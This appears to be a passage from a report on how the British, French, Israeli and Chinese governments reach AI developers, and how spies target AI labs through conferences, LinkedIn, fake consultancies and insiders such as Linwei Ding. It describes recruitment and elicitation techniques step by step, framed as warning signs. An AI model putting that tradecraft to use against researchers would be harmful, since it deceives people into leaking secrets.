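American agencies deal mostly with companies based in their own country. Few other governments can, because the developers of the most capable models are American. Britain has to ask those developers for access, and an Israeli intelligence unit kept its recordings on Microsoft's servers. American companies that supply foreign governments must consider the US government's wishes as well as their customers'. France and China have strong developers of their own and depend less on foreign ones, but Chinese companies have a legal duty to help the state's intelligence agencies.

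### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain created the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to test advanced models. It deals with developers on the government's behalf, much as CAISI does in the United States. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

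Developers have given the institute more than their models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October 2025 that they had also shared documents, non-public tools and details of their safeguards with British and American testers. A tester who knows how a safeguard works can attack its weak points directly instead of guessing where they are.

The UK government has put some of these relationships in writing. In its *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company agreed to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange information about new security risks and signs that AI progress is speeding up. Memoranda like this record what both sides intend, but they give a government little to enforce if a company changes its mind.

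The AI Security Institute's clearest public link to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, is Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director. He was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the institute. The institute also has national-security figures on its advisory board. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. When ministers gave the institute its current name in February 2025, they said it would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

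These links do not show that GCHQ chooses the tests or gets copies of the models. But a developer should expect a serious finding about hacking to reach the National Cyber Security Centre, because its job is to warn British organisations about such dangers. The institute may also share findings abroad. In May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to share information on what frontier models can do, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*.

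In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that report is right, the companies may have been following their own government's wishes. Testing was voluntary, so British officials had no legal way to require it.

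Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in British AI policy. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed a national law, telling the BBC in December that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

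Reynolds has a point about unreleased models. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that kept the model in California and sold it elsewhere first. Goodwill doesn't guarantee access either, as events in September showed. A law that applied only when a company wanted to sell to British customers would be easier to enforce, but testers would then see the model later than they do now. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Companies might tell it less if they thought it would soon have the power to punish them.

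### How smaller British firms reach the agencies

The British government launched the National Security Strategic Investment Fund in 2018 with the state-owned British Business Bank, following the model of In-Q-Tel. The fund invests in young companies whose technology has both civilian and security uses. A founder can turn the money down, but once the fund owns part of the company, the founder may find it harder to refuse an agency that wants to trial its technology.

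His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), an engineering centre near Milton Keynes, builds equipment for the national-security community. Through its Co-Creation programme, it publishes technical problems and invites companies and universities to propose solutions. Like the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, it can do this only for problems it is willing to disclose. Projects have typically lasted about 12 weeks, with up to £60,000 for each organisation. These sums are small for an AI developer, but they suit a university team or a start-up that wants to find out whether the government is a realistic customer.

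### France and Mistral

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces founded AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, in May 2024. Its tasks include working out how the ministry should deal with the AI industry while "maintaining our sovereignty", according to the ministry's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. The agency had just over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to have 300 by 2026.

AMIAD's main partner among developers of language models is Mistral, a Paris company. In March 2025 the two arranged to sign a first protocol at the opening of AMIAD's research centre, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). That December the ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision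 making*. A framework agreement sets general terms for later orders of particular products.

This agreement lets the armed forces use Mistral's models, along with public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the software would run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry and Mistral also do research together, and Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems (software built into equipment) among the subjects.

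France therefore has some protection from what happened to Britain in September, because the White House cannot simply tell Mistral to withhold a model. The protection is incomplete, since Mistral relies on American chips. Mistral's models are also less capable than the best American ones. A ministry that mainly wants help with staff work and searching documents can probably accept that gap, but the gap matters more for finding flaws in software, where an opponent may have the better model.

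Nothing public suggests that the ministry forced Mistral to sign, and a large government customer is valuable to a European company with much richer American rivals. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it prohibits any military uses. Even if it does, Mistral would have difficulty enforcing the ban, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Microsoft's engineers and the unit then built a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where the unit stored recordings of millions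 of Palestinians' phone calls. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200, which one source said made the work "much easier".

The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought Microsoft's services. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

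Microsoft denied knowing about the surveillance, and a spokesperson said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. In May 2025, before the investigation came out, Microsoft (2025) announced that its own review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

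The journalists' report led to a second review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, because the company does not open customers' files in such investigations. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

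The evidence that Israel's military used this storage is therefore strong. The military had said after the story appeared that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. The claim about airstrikes is weaker because it depends on anonymous intelligence officers, and Microsoft could neither confirm nor refute it without opening the files, which it did not do in its review.

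In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft for its full findings. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft was reported to have dismissed the head of its Israeli business. Microsoft published its final account in June, but it leaves out the staff departures in Israel, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes five changes, including stricter checks before national-security contracts, a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously, and a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The company does not explain what prompted the review. One plausible reason is that an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell managers at headquarters,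 so Microsoft could question its staff honestly and still get the wrong answer.

The withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved its data within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian. Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with other cloud services, translation software and help with cybersecurity.

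Microsoft had more practical control over its service than Anthropic had over Claude, because it ran the servers and could turn the service off. It also had less to lose, since its customer was a foreign government's ministry that accounted for a small part of its sales, whereas Anthropic had defied its own government.

In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned of another danger of relying on a foreign supplier. It said courts in Europe might respond to suspected human-rights violations by ordering cloud companies to restrict services or hand over data. Unit 8200 went ahead with a foreign supplier despite the warning.

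### Who wins Chinese military AI contracts?

Chinese leaders have tried since 1978 to bring military and civilian industry closer together. At first, Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping expanded, also helps the People's Liberation Army use civilian technology. Chinese officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals appear unchanged. They have described the policy as normal practice that the United States also follows. This is partly true, as Silicon Valley's history shows.

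*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the largest public study of the results. The researchers, from Georgetown's CSET, collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found that 3,789 organisations had bid and 1,560 had won at least one contract, and they looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

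| Type of supplier | Organisations, of the 338 | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The third group won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two, but state-owned companies received most of the money. The biggest state-owned winner was the electronics group CETC, with 90 contracts. Part of CETC's role in military-civil fusion is to build civilian technology into military electronics, which makes it a kind of go-between.

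iFlytek Digital led the companies with no declared state ownership, with 20 contracts, one of them for a speech-processing and translation system. It used to be a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and iFlytek executives were still among its ultimate owners after the parent sold its shares in 2021. A drone maker, Sichuan Tengden, shows how blurred these categories can be. A former designer of state-built fighter aircraft founded it, provincial governments invested in it, and it sold a complete combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force.

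Among universities, the PLA still relies heavily on the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which have long worked on weapons and together won 114 contracts. But civilian universities with many foreign partners also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties had rated it low risk. A foreign researcher therefore can't rely on a partner's reputation as purely civilian.

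The study's main weakness is that it covers only published notices, so it leaves out secret contracts. It is also missing some notices from early 2023. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and the rest total only $535.5 million, a tiny fraction of Chinese military spending. The researchers also warn that many companies with no declared state ownership almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The study is good evidence that particular organisations sold AI to the PLA, but it can't show what share of the PLA's AI comes from private firms.

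Most of these suppliers probably did not need to be forced. Thousands of organisations competed for contracts, and a small public contract can lead to more profitable work that the PLA doesn't advertise. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies and tax incentives for civilian companies that adapt their products for military use. A private company can ignore a tender, although one that depends on local officials for permits and loans may feel less free to do so.

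### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights.

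Chinese officials reject the idea that the law turns companies into spies. In 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, said China had not asked companies to spy on other countries and would not. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as telephone equipment, said he would refuse such a request. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued that Chinese law did not allow the state to make it plant secret access points in its products. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a company could resist the government in practice, and he saw little reason to think it could.

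Clarke has the better argument about refusal, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an intelligence agency. But an agency's power to give an order doesn't show that it has given one. British officials inspected Huawei's equipment for years and in 2019 reported serious security flaws, which they attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

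A company's denial is also weak evidence, because a company that had cooperated would have to keep it secret and would give the same answer as one that had never received a request. In November 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese military access to customer data and helping it against American targets. Alibaba called the claims nonsense, and the Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected them. The newspaper could not verify the memo's claims, and outsiders lack the underlying intelligence they would need to judge them.

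The contracts in the CSET study do not establish whether a supplier shared its foreign customers' data. iFlytek Digital's 20 awards, for example, show only that it supplied the PLA. Similarly, an American firm can sell software to the Pentagon without giving the NSA access to its customers' files.

Britain also has compulsory powers, although its model testing is voluntary. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order communications companies to maintain the technical ability to give the authorities access to data. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order for its encrypted storage, and Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. A judicial commissioner must approve these orders and companies can challenge them, whereas Chinese companies have no comparable protection.

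### Four countries compared

| Country | Who starts the contact | Can a firm refuse? | Who stands between the two sides | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government, for model tests and HMGCC projects | Yes, except for orders under laws such as the Investigatory Powers Act | AI Security Institute, the investment fund, HMGCC | Memoranda, problems to solve, some test results |
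| France | Unclear for Mistral; the ministry awards the contract | Apparently, though the terms are secret | AMIAD | The agreement's length, its users and some research topics |
| Israel, in the Microsoft case | Unit 8200's commander | Yes; Microsoft withdrew some services | The defence ministry, which holds the contracts, and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary | Leaks and Microsoft's own summaries |
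| China | The PLA, through tenders; intelligence agencies, by request | A tender, yes; an intelligence request, not lawfully | State-owned groups such as CETC, for some military work | Many contract notices, but no intelligence requests |

China's military is in one respect easier to study than the Pentagon. Researchers could count thousands of its AI-related award notices, which list the winners' names and often prices, whereas outsiders cannot look up the Pentagon's Other Transaction agreements in the same way. But journalists in Britain, France and the United States can question the companies, and staff can sometimes leak what they know. The Microsoft case became public because employees and intelligence officers talked to reporters. A Chinese engineer who did the same would be taking a much greater risk, including prison, so a lack of similar stories from China is only weak evidence that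 similar arrangements don't exist there.

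## How do intelligence services use these routes to reach people and secrets?

Conferences, think tanks and job offers are as useful to spies as to honest researchers and salesmen. A foreign intelligence service can learn a good deal about an AI laboratory from the laboratory's publications. To learn the rest, the service must break into the laboratory's computers or find a person who will help. Lotz reported that the NSA now helps AI companies with counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping such spying.

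### Why spies like these routes

A spy first has to find people with access, and conferences gather them in one place. In *Spy Schools*, the journalist Daniel Golden points out that a campus might have only one or two professors a spy cares about, while the right conference could have dozens of useful people. At a cybersecurity conference at Georgetown University in 2016, he noticed a man without a name tag listening from the back of the balcony. The man said he was from the Russian embassy, although Russia was not among the 40 countries officially represented. He may have been an ordinary diplomat, but the other guests had no way to tell.

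Intelligence services can reach people more cheaply on LinkedIn than at conferences, because one officer at a desk can contact thousands. British intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese state actors had approached more than 20,000 Britons on LinkedIn, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FDD Uncovers Likely Chinese Intelligence Operation Targeting Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees* (2025). German intelligence had earlier counted at least 10,000 targets, and French intelligence more than 4,000 on LinkedIn and similar sites. These are counts of people approached, most of whom presumably did not respond.

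People in these fields also benefit from being open. Researchers who answer strangers' questions gain collaborators and invitations. Officials looking for work list their security clearances on their profiles because contractors want to hire people who have them. Unexpected messages are normal too. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, has cold-called start-ups for years, and headhunters approach people every day. An engineer who assumed that every such message came from a spy would miss many good offers.

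American agencies use the same methods. Golden told WhoWhatWhy that the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry in the mid-1970s, found at least 300 academics secretly helping the CIA with leads and introductions. A former FBI agent said that at conferences in the United States, "foreign intelligence officers try to collect Americans; we try to collect them".

### From a first meeting to a request for secrets

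One former CIA officer, whom Golden calls R, recruited many scientists at conferences abroad. He looked through a list of upcoming conferences and picked a scientist who had spoken at the same one at least twice, and so would probably return. Trainees at the CIA and NSA compiled a profile of the target, including the names of college teachers. R then invented a company, with a website, business cards, and phone and credit-card records, and attended the conference posing as a businessman.

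Officers call the first encounter a "bump". R would find the scientist at the edge of the welcome party, ask "Do you hate crowds as much as I do?" and walk away. He made sure nobody else noticed, since the scientist's own government might have sent someone to watch. Over the next few days he made sure they kept running into each other. He might praise an article the scientist had written while pretending to have forgotten the author. Then, over lunch, he would say that his company admired the scientist's work and wanted to pay for a project, offering perhaps $1,000 to $5,000 to a Pakistani scientist and more to a Korean one. Taking the money put the scientist in R's power, because exposure could end the scientist's career or, in some countries, lead to their death.

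Chinese officers look for similar openings. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States. He admitted that his handlers wanted to know whether a target disliked his job, had money troubles or had children to support. Yeo's own recruitment began after he gave a talk in Beijing, when people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports.

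Elicitation means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose. Suppose a spy wants to know how many chips a laboratory used to train its latest model. If he asks one of its engineers directly, she may refuse to answer. But if he says confidently that it must have been about 20,000, she may correct him, because experts dislike leaving mistakes uncorrected. He might also tell her something about a rival laboratory so that she feels obliged to share information in return. Asking for an opinion works too. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026), the US Army warned in 2024 that strangers on Reddit and Discord were asking its people for their views on subjects such as Taiwan and Ukraine, and that harmless questions could become more sensitive over time.

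If one engineer reveals the number of chips, another how long the training took and a third which approach failed, a competent analyst can work out much of what the laboratory wanted to hide, even if none of the answers is classified.

The request for secrets usually comes late and resembles the earlier work. By then the target has written a report from public sources, and the client wants information that is not on the internet.

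| Stage | What the target sees | What should arouse suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | A job advertisement, or nothing | Vague work for which a clearance seems to be the main qualification |
| First contact | A friendly stranger or a recruiter's message | A firm whose staff and clients nobody can trace |
| Relationship | Praise, meals, repeated chance meetings | Someone who knows the target's work well but avoids the target's colleagues |
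| Elicitation | Requests for opinions, confident mistakes | Questions that move from published work to an employer's plans |
| Paid task | A short report or a free trip | Far too much money, such as $1,000 for two pages |
| Request | A follow-up to the last report | A demand for material that is not public, or for secrecy about the client |

An honest but badly organised consultancy might show several of these signs. The last sign is the most reliable, because a legitimate client has no good reason to pay someone to reveal another organisation's secrets.

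### The CIA's conferences for Iranian scientists

Sometimes an intelligence service creates the whole event. Under President George W. Bush, the CIA began trying to persuade Iran's nuclear scientists to defect, in a programme called Operation Brain Drain. It could not easily approach them in Iran, so it invited them to scientific conferences in friendly or neutral countries.

According to a former intelligence officer who knew the operation, the CIA first chose a scientist to target, in consultation with Israel. It then found a businessman who would give a respected scientific institute between $500,000 and $2 million of the agency's money to hold a conference. The businessman knew he was helping the CIA but not why, and the agency used him only once. The institute did not know the CIA was involved. The conference covered an area of nuclear physics that had civilian uses and matched the scientist's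 research, so that Iran would have a reason to let him attend.

Iran sent guards with its scientists, and the CIA had to get past them. In one case, kitchen staff working for the agency poisoned the guards' meal, making them too ill to work. In another, an officer knocked on a scientist's hotel door while the guards slept, said he was from the CIA and invited him to fly to the United States. Before answering any questions, he told the scientist to pick up the ice bucket as an excuse for being in the corridor if a guard woke. The plan had nearly failed after months of preparation because the conference hotel cost $75 more than the scientist's superiors would pay.

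Golden's account depends heavily on unnamed former officers. One said that enough scientists had defected, through conferences and other routes, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. He was in a position to know but also had reason to think well of the operation. Two academics supported parts of one story, about an Iranian centrifuge engineer who defected and took a doctorate at MIT. One, an MIT professor, remembered such a man in his laboratory. This is decent evidence that the engineer existed, but not that he left Iran through a conference.

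A well-known host and real speakers therefore do not prove that an event is what it seems, since in this case they had been deceived too. The CIA also uses contractors to run less dramatic conferences, where its analysts learn from scholars. The invitations do not mention the agency, and speakers receive about $1,000. One political scientist did not realise who the clients were until he saw people in the audience with only first names on their name tags.

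Watching who attends conferences can also mislead intelligence services. CIA informants noticed that Iraqi chemists and biologists kept appearing at international symposia and taking many notes, as scientists with nothing to hide also do. The informants' observations helped persuade the Bush administration, wrongly, that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction.

### False consultancies and recruiters

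On February 6, 2025, during mass layoffs of US federal workers, an advertisement headed "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees" appeared on the Washington page of Craigslist. It led to the website of Wavemax Innov, supposedly a research organisation in Singapore. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, traced it to a group of five companies. Only one of them, a Chinese internet firm called Smiao Intelligence, seemed to be real.

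Lesser checked records of which websites have shared a server and found that all five companies' sites had been on one server, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, that hosted nothing else. Four of the five used the same little-known Chinese email provider. Wavemax had copied the website of a roofing company in New Jersey and used RAND's wording to describe its own independence. Another firm, RiverMerge Strategies, listed clients whose names and logos came from design samples on Pinterest. A third, Dustrategy, described a search for an AI researcher among its past work. According to The Japan Times (2025), Lesser said that the firms were after AI researchers as well as former officials.

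The technical evidence leaves little doubt that someone in China ran the sites together. The think tank also relied on a program that rated some of the sites' text as probably written by AI, but this adds almost nothing, since honest firms use AI to write their websites too. The claim that Chinese intelligence was behind the sites is inferred from what the firms wanted and from older cases. This inference is reasonable, because it's hard to see a commercial reason for creating four fake consultancies interested in people with government experience. But Lesser did not find an intelligence officer or a victim.

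That September Lesser and a colleague exposed another group of fake firms, including one that had advertised in Colorado Springs, a city surrounded by military bases (Government Executive, 2025). By early 2026 he had found more than 100 websites in a wider network, but he had no clear evidence of how many people they had persuaded to share secrets. One firm from the September group offered a former senior State Department official money for an analysis of American plans for Venezuela, weeks before the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. The official told Nextgov/FCW about the offer to warn others.

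Other evidence suggests that such approaches work. In 2025, the Justice Department announced at least five cases against current or former government staff accused of passing sensitive material to foreign services, mostly China's, and nearly all had begun with online contact. Yeo had collected more than 400 résumés through a fake consultancy, over 90% of them from military and government staff with clearances. A U.S. Coast Guard notice described a foreign agent instructed to create a LinkedIn company page, post a job and track federal employees who had marked themselves as looking for work.

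The same method has appeared in Britain. In November 2025 MI5, the domestic security service, warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles that it said were recruiting for China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the House of Commons that the targets included economists, think-tank employees and consultants who worked with the government. China's embassy called the accusation a fabrication. MI5 published no evidence that outsiders could check, but naming the profiles was useful because anyone who had dealt with them could come forward.

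Think-tank researchers are attractive targets because they talk to officials and already write reports for money, so a stranger who commissions a paper on American AI policy is making a normal request. A real institution can also serve as cover. In 2017, a supposed headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a real think tank. Mallory, who was deep in debt, sold secret documents for $25,000. A court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

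### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

An employee can take secrets without a spy asking for them. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, how they communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use this information to train large models more cheaply.

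In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. The Wire China (2026) reported that he pitched it that November in Beijing, at an event held by the investment firm MiraclePlus. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits talented people from abroad, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power.

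In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Ding's lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, so prosecutors were asking the jury to speculate (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). The FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said after the verdict that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

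On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his theft would help the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

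Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to repay more than $189,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that another Californian engineer, Chenguang Gong, got 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to stealing secrets about missile detection. Gong's files concerned weapons systems made for the government, which may explain much of the difference in prison time.

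MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment partnerships. It used a law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions do not establish that MiraclePlus knew what Ding had copied.

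Although his case is therefore poor evidence of Chinese spying, it does illustrate how easily one employee could copy valuable secrets. An intelligence service with a willing employee could have done at least as well. According to the original indictment, Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He assured an investigator that he had deleted them. Google searched its records and found the earlier copies only after it learned of his pitch in Beijing. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work there.

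### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the warning that never came

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and US rules keep its best ones out of China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with no visible record in the field, began buying Nvidia's chips in 2024 and spent billions of dollars on them. It built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba, which could then use chips it was not allowed to import. Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who ran Megaspeed until 2025, knew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

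On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had watched Alice Huang for about a year because of her ties to China, and that officials feared she could learn about Nvidia's plans. The officials did not believe that Jensen Huang knew she might be collecting information, according to *House chairs ask Jensen Huang to explain reported spy link* (Constantin, 2026). A memo that circulated among senior policymakers in the spring went further, describing her as a recruit of the Ministry of State Security, sent to learn about American chips and perhaps to encourage Jensen Huang to press for more exports to China (TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026)). Nobody has proved these claims, and neither Alice Huang nor Jensen Huang faces charges.

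Jensen Huang told members of Congress in a closed hearing on December 1 that he had not believed she was a spy. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports that he denied ever giving her confidential or sensitive information. Nvidia has said that it does not share classified information with customers, and that customers do not ask it to lobby Washington over China. The denial about classified information does not address the main concern, because a chief executive's most useful secrets, such as what his company will build next or what he plans to tell the President, are mostly not classified.

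The agencies' reported conclusions are weaker than the spring memo. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reported that the FBI had assessed that US intelligence does not show Alice Huang to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence, and that the CIA had no clear indication that she held sensitive national-security information or passed any to China. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and gave no source for either assessment, so both need caution. It also reported that US Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department had not concluded whether she was a spy.

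Even if Xinhua is right, the assessments do not clear her. They cover only what the available intelligence shows, and the CIA's addresses only whether she had or passed information, not whether anyone asked her to. On December 8 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with China's main spy agency (Gooding, 2026, *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*). Contact does not prove recruitment, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help intelligence agencies that ask, and a businesswoman might answer an officer's questions without wanting to or being of much use. The public evidence is good reason to investigate but far too thin to reach a verdict.

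On the same day, prosecutors in New York added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to a criminal case they had opened in March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he and two other men sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also allege that Shao's companies hid who the real buyers were, and that the conspirators put out dummy servers to satisfy American inspectors, in place of the ones they had already shipped.

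AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the American Yih-Shyan Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and the Taiwanese citizen Ruei-Tsang Chang are at large. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had told Congress that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A conviction would show that he was mistaken about his customer, but not that Alice Huang was a spy.

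Jensen Huang also said he had never received a defensive briefing about her, which is a security agency's warning to a person or firm that a foreign service may be targeting them. TechSpot reported that President Trump learned of the relationship in 2025 but chose not to act. If both accounts are true, the President knew of the suspicion but Huang, who could have protected Nvidia's secrets, did not. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" (CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026)).

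Officials may have had good reasons to stay silent. A warning could have revealed that they were listening to Alice Huang's communications, and Jensen Huang might have changed how he behaved towards her. If she was innocent, the warning could have ruined her business. But without naming her, officials could have told Nvidia's security staff to be careful with new customers that buy huge numbers of chips and have no record in the industry. Nvidia's spokesman told Semafor that the company was confident the government would tell it if anyone was a threat to American industry, but after this affair companies should not assume that it will.

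### Which safeguards work?

The best public evidence for defensive briefings is a case at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. In 2017 one of its engineers accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university, where he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security who was using a false name. Xu's side paid for the trip. By January 2018 Xu was asking for details of design processes, but the FBI had already contacted GE and the engineer was cooperating. With the company's approval, the engineer sent a harmless document and kept talking to Xu. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived that April, and an American judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

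In this case the warning came early enough for the company to act, and the engineer had a reason to cooperate. But this is one success, which the government chose to publicise. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many briefings they give or how often people ignore the advice.

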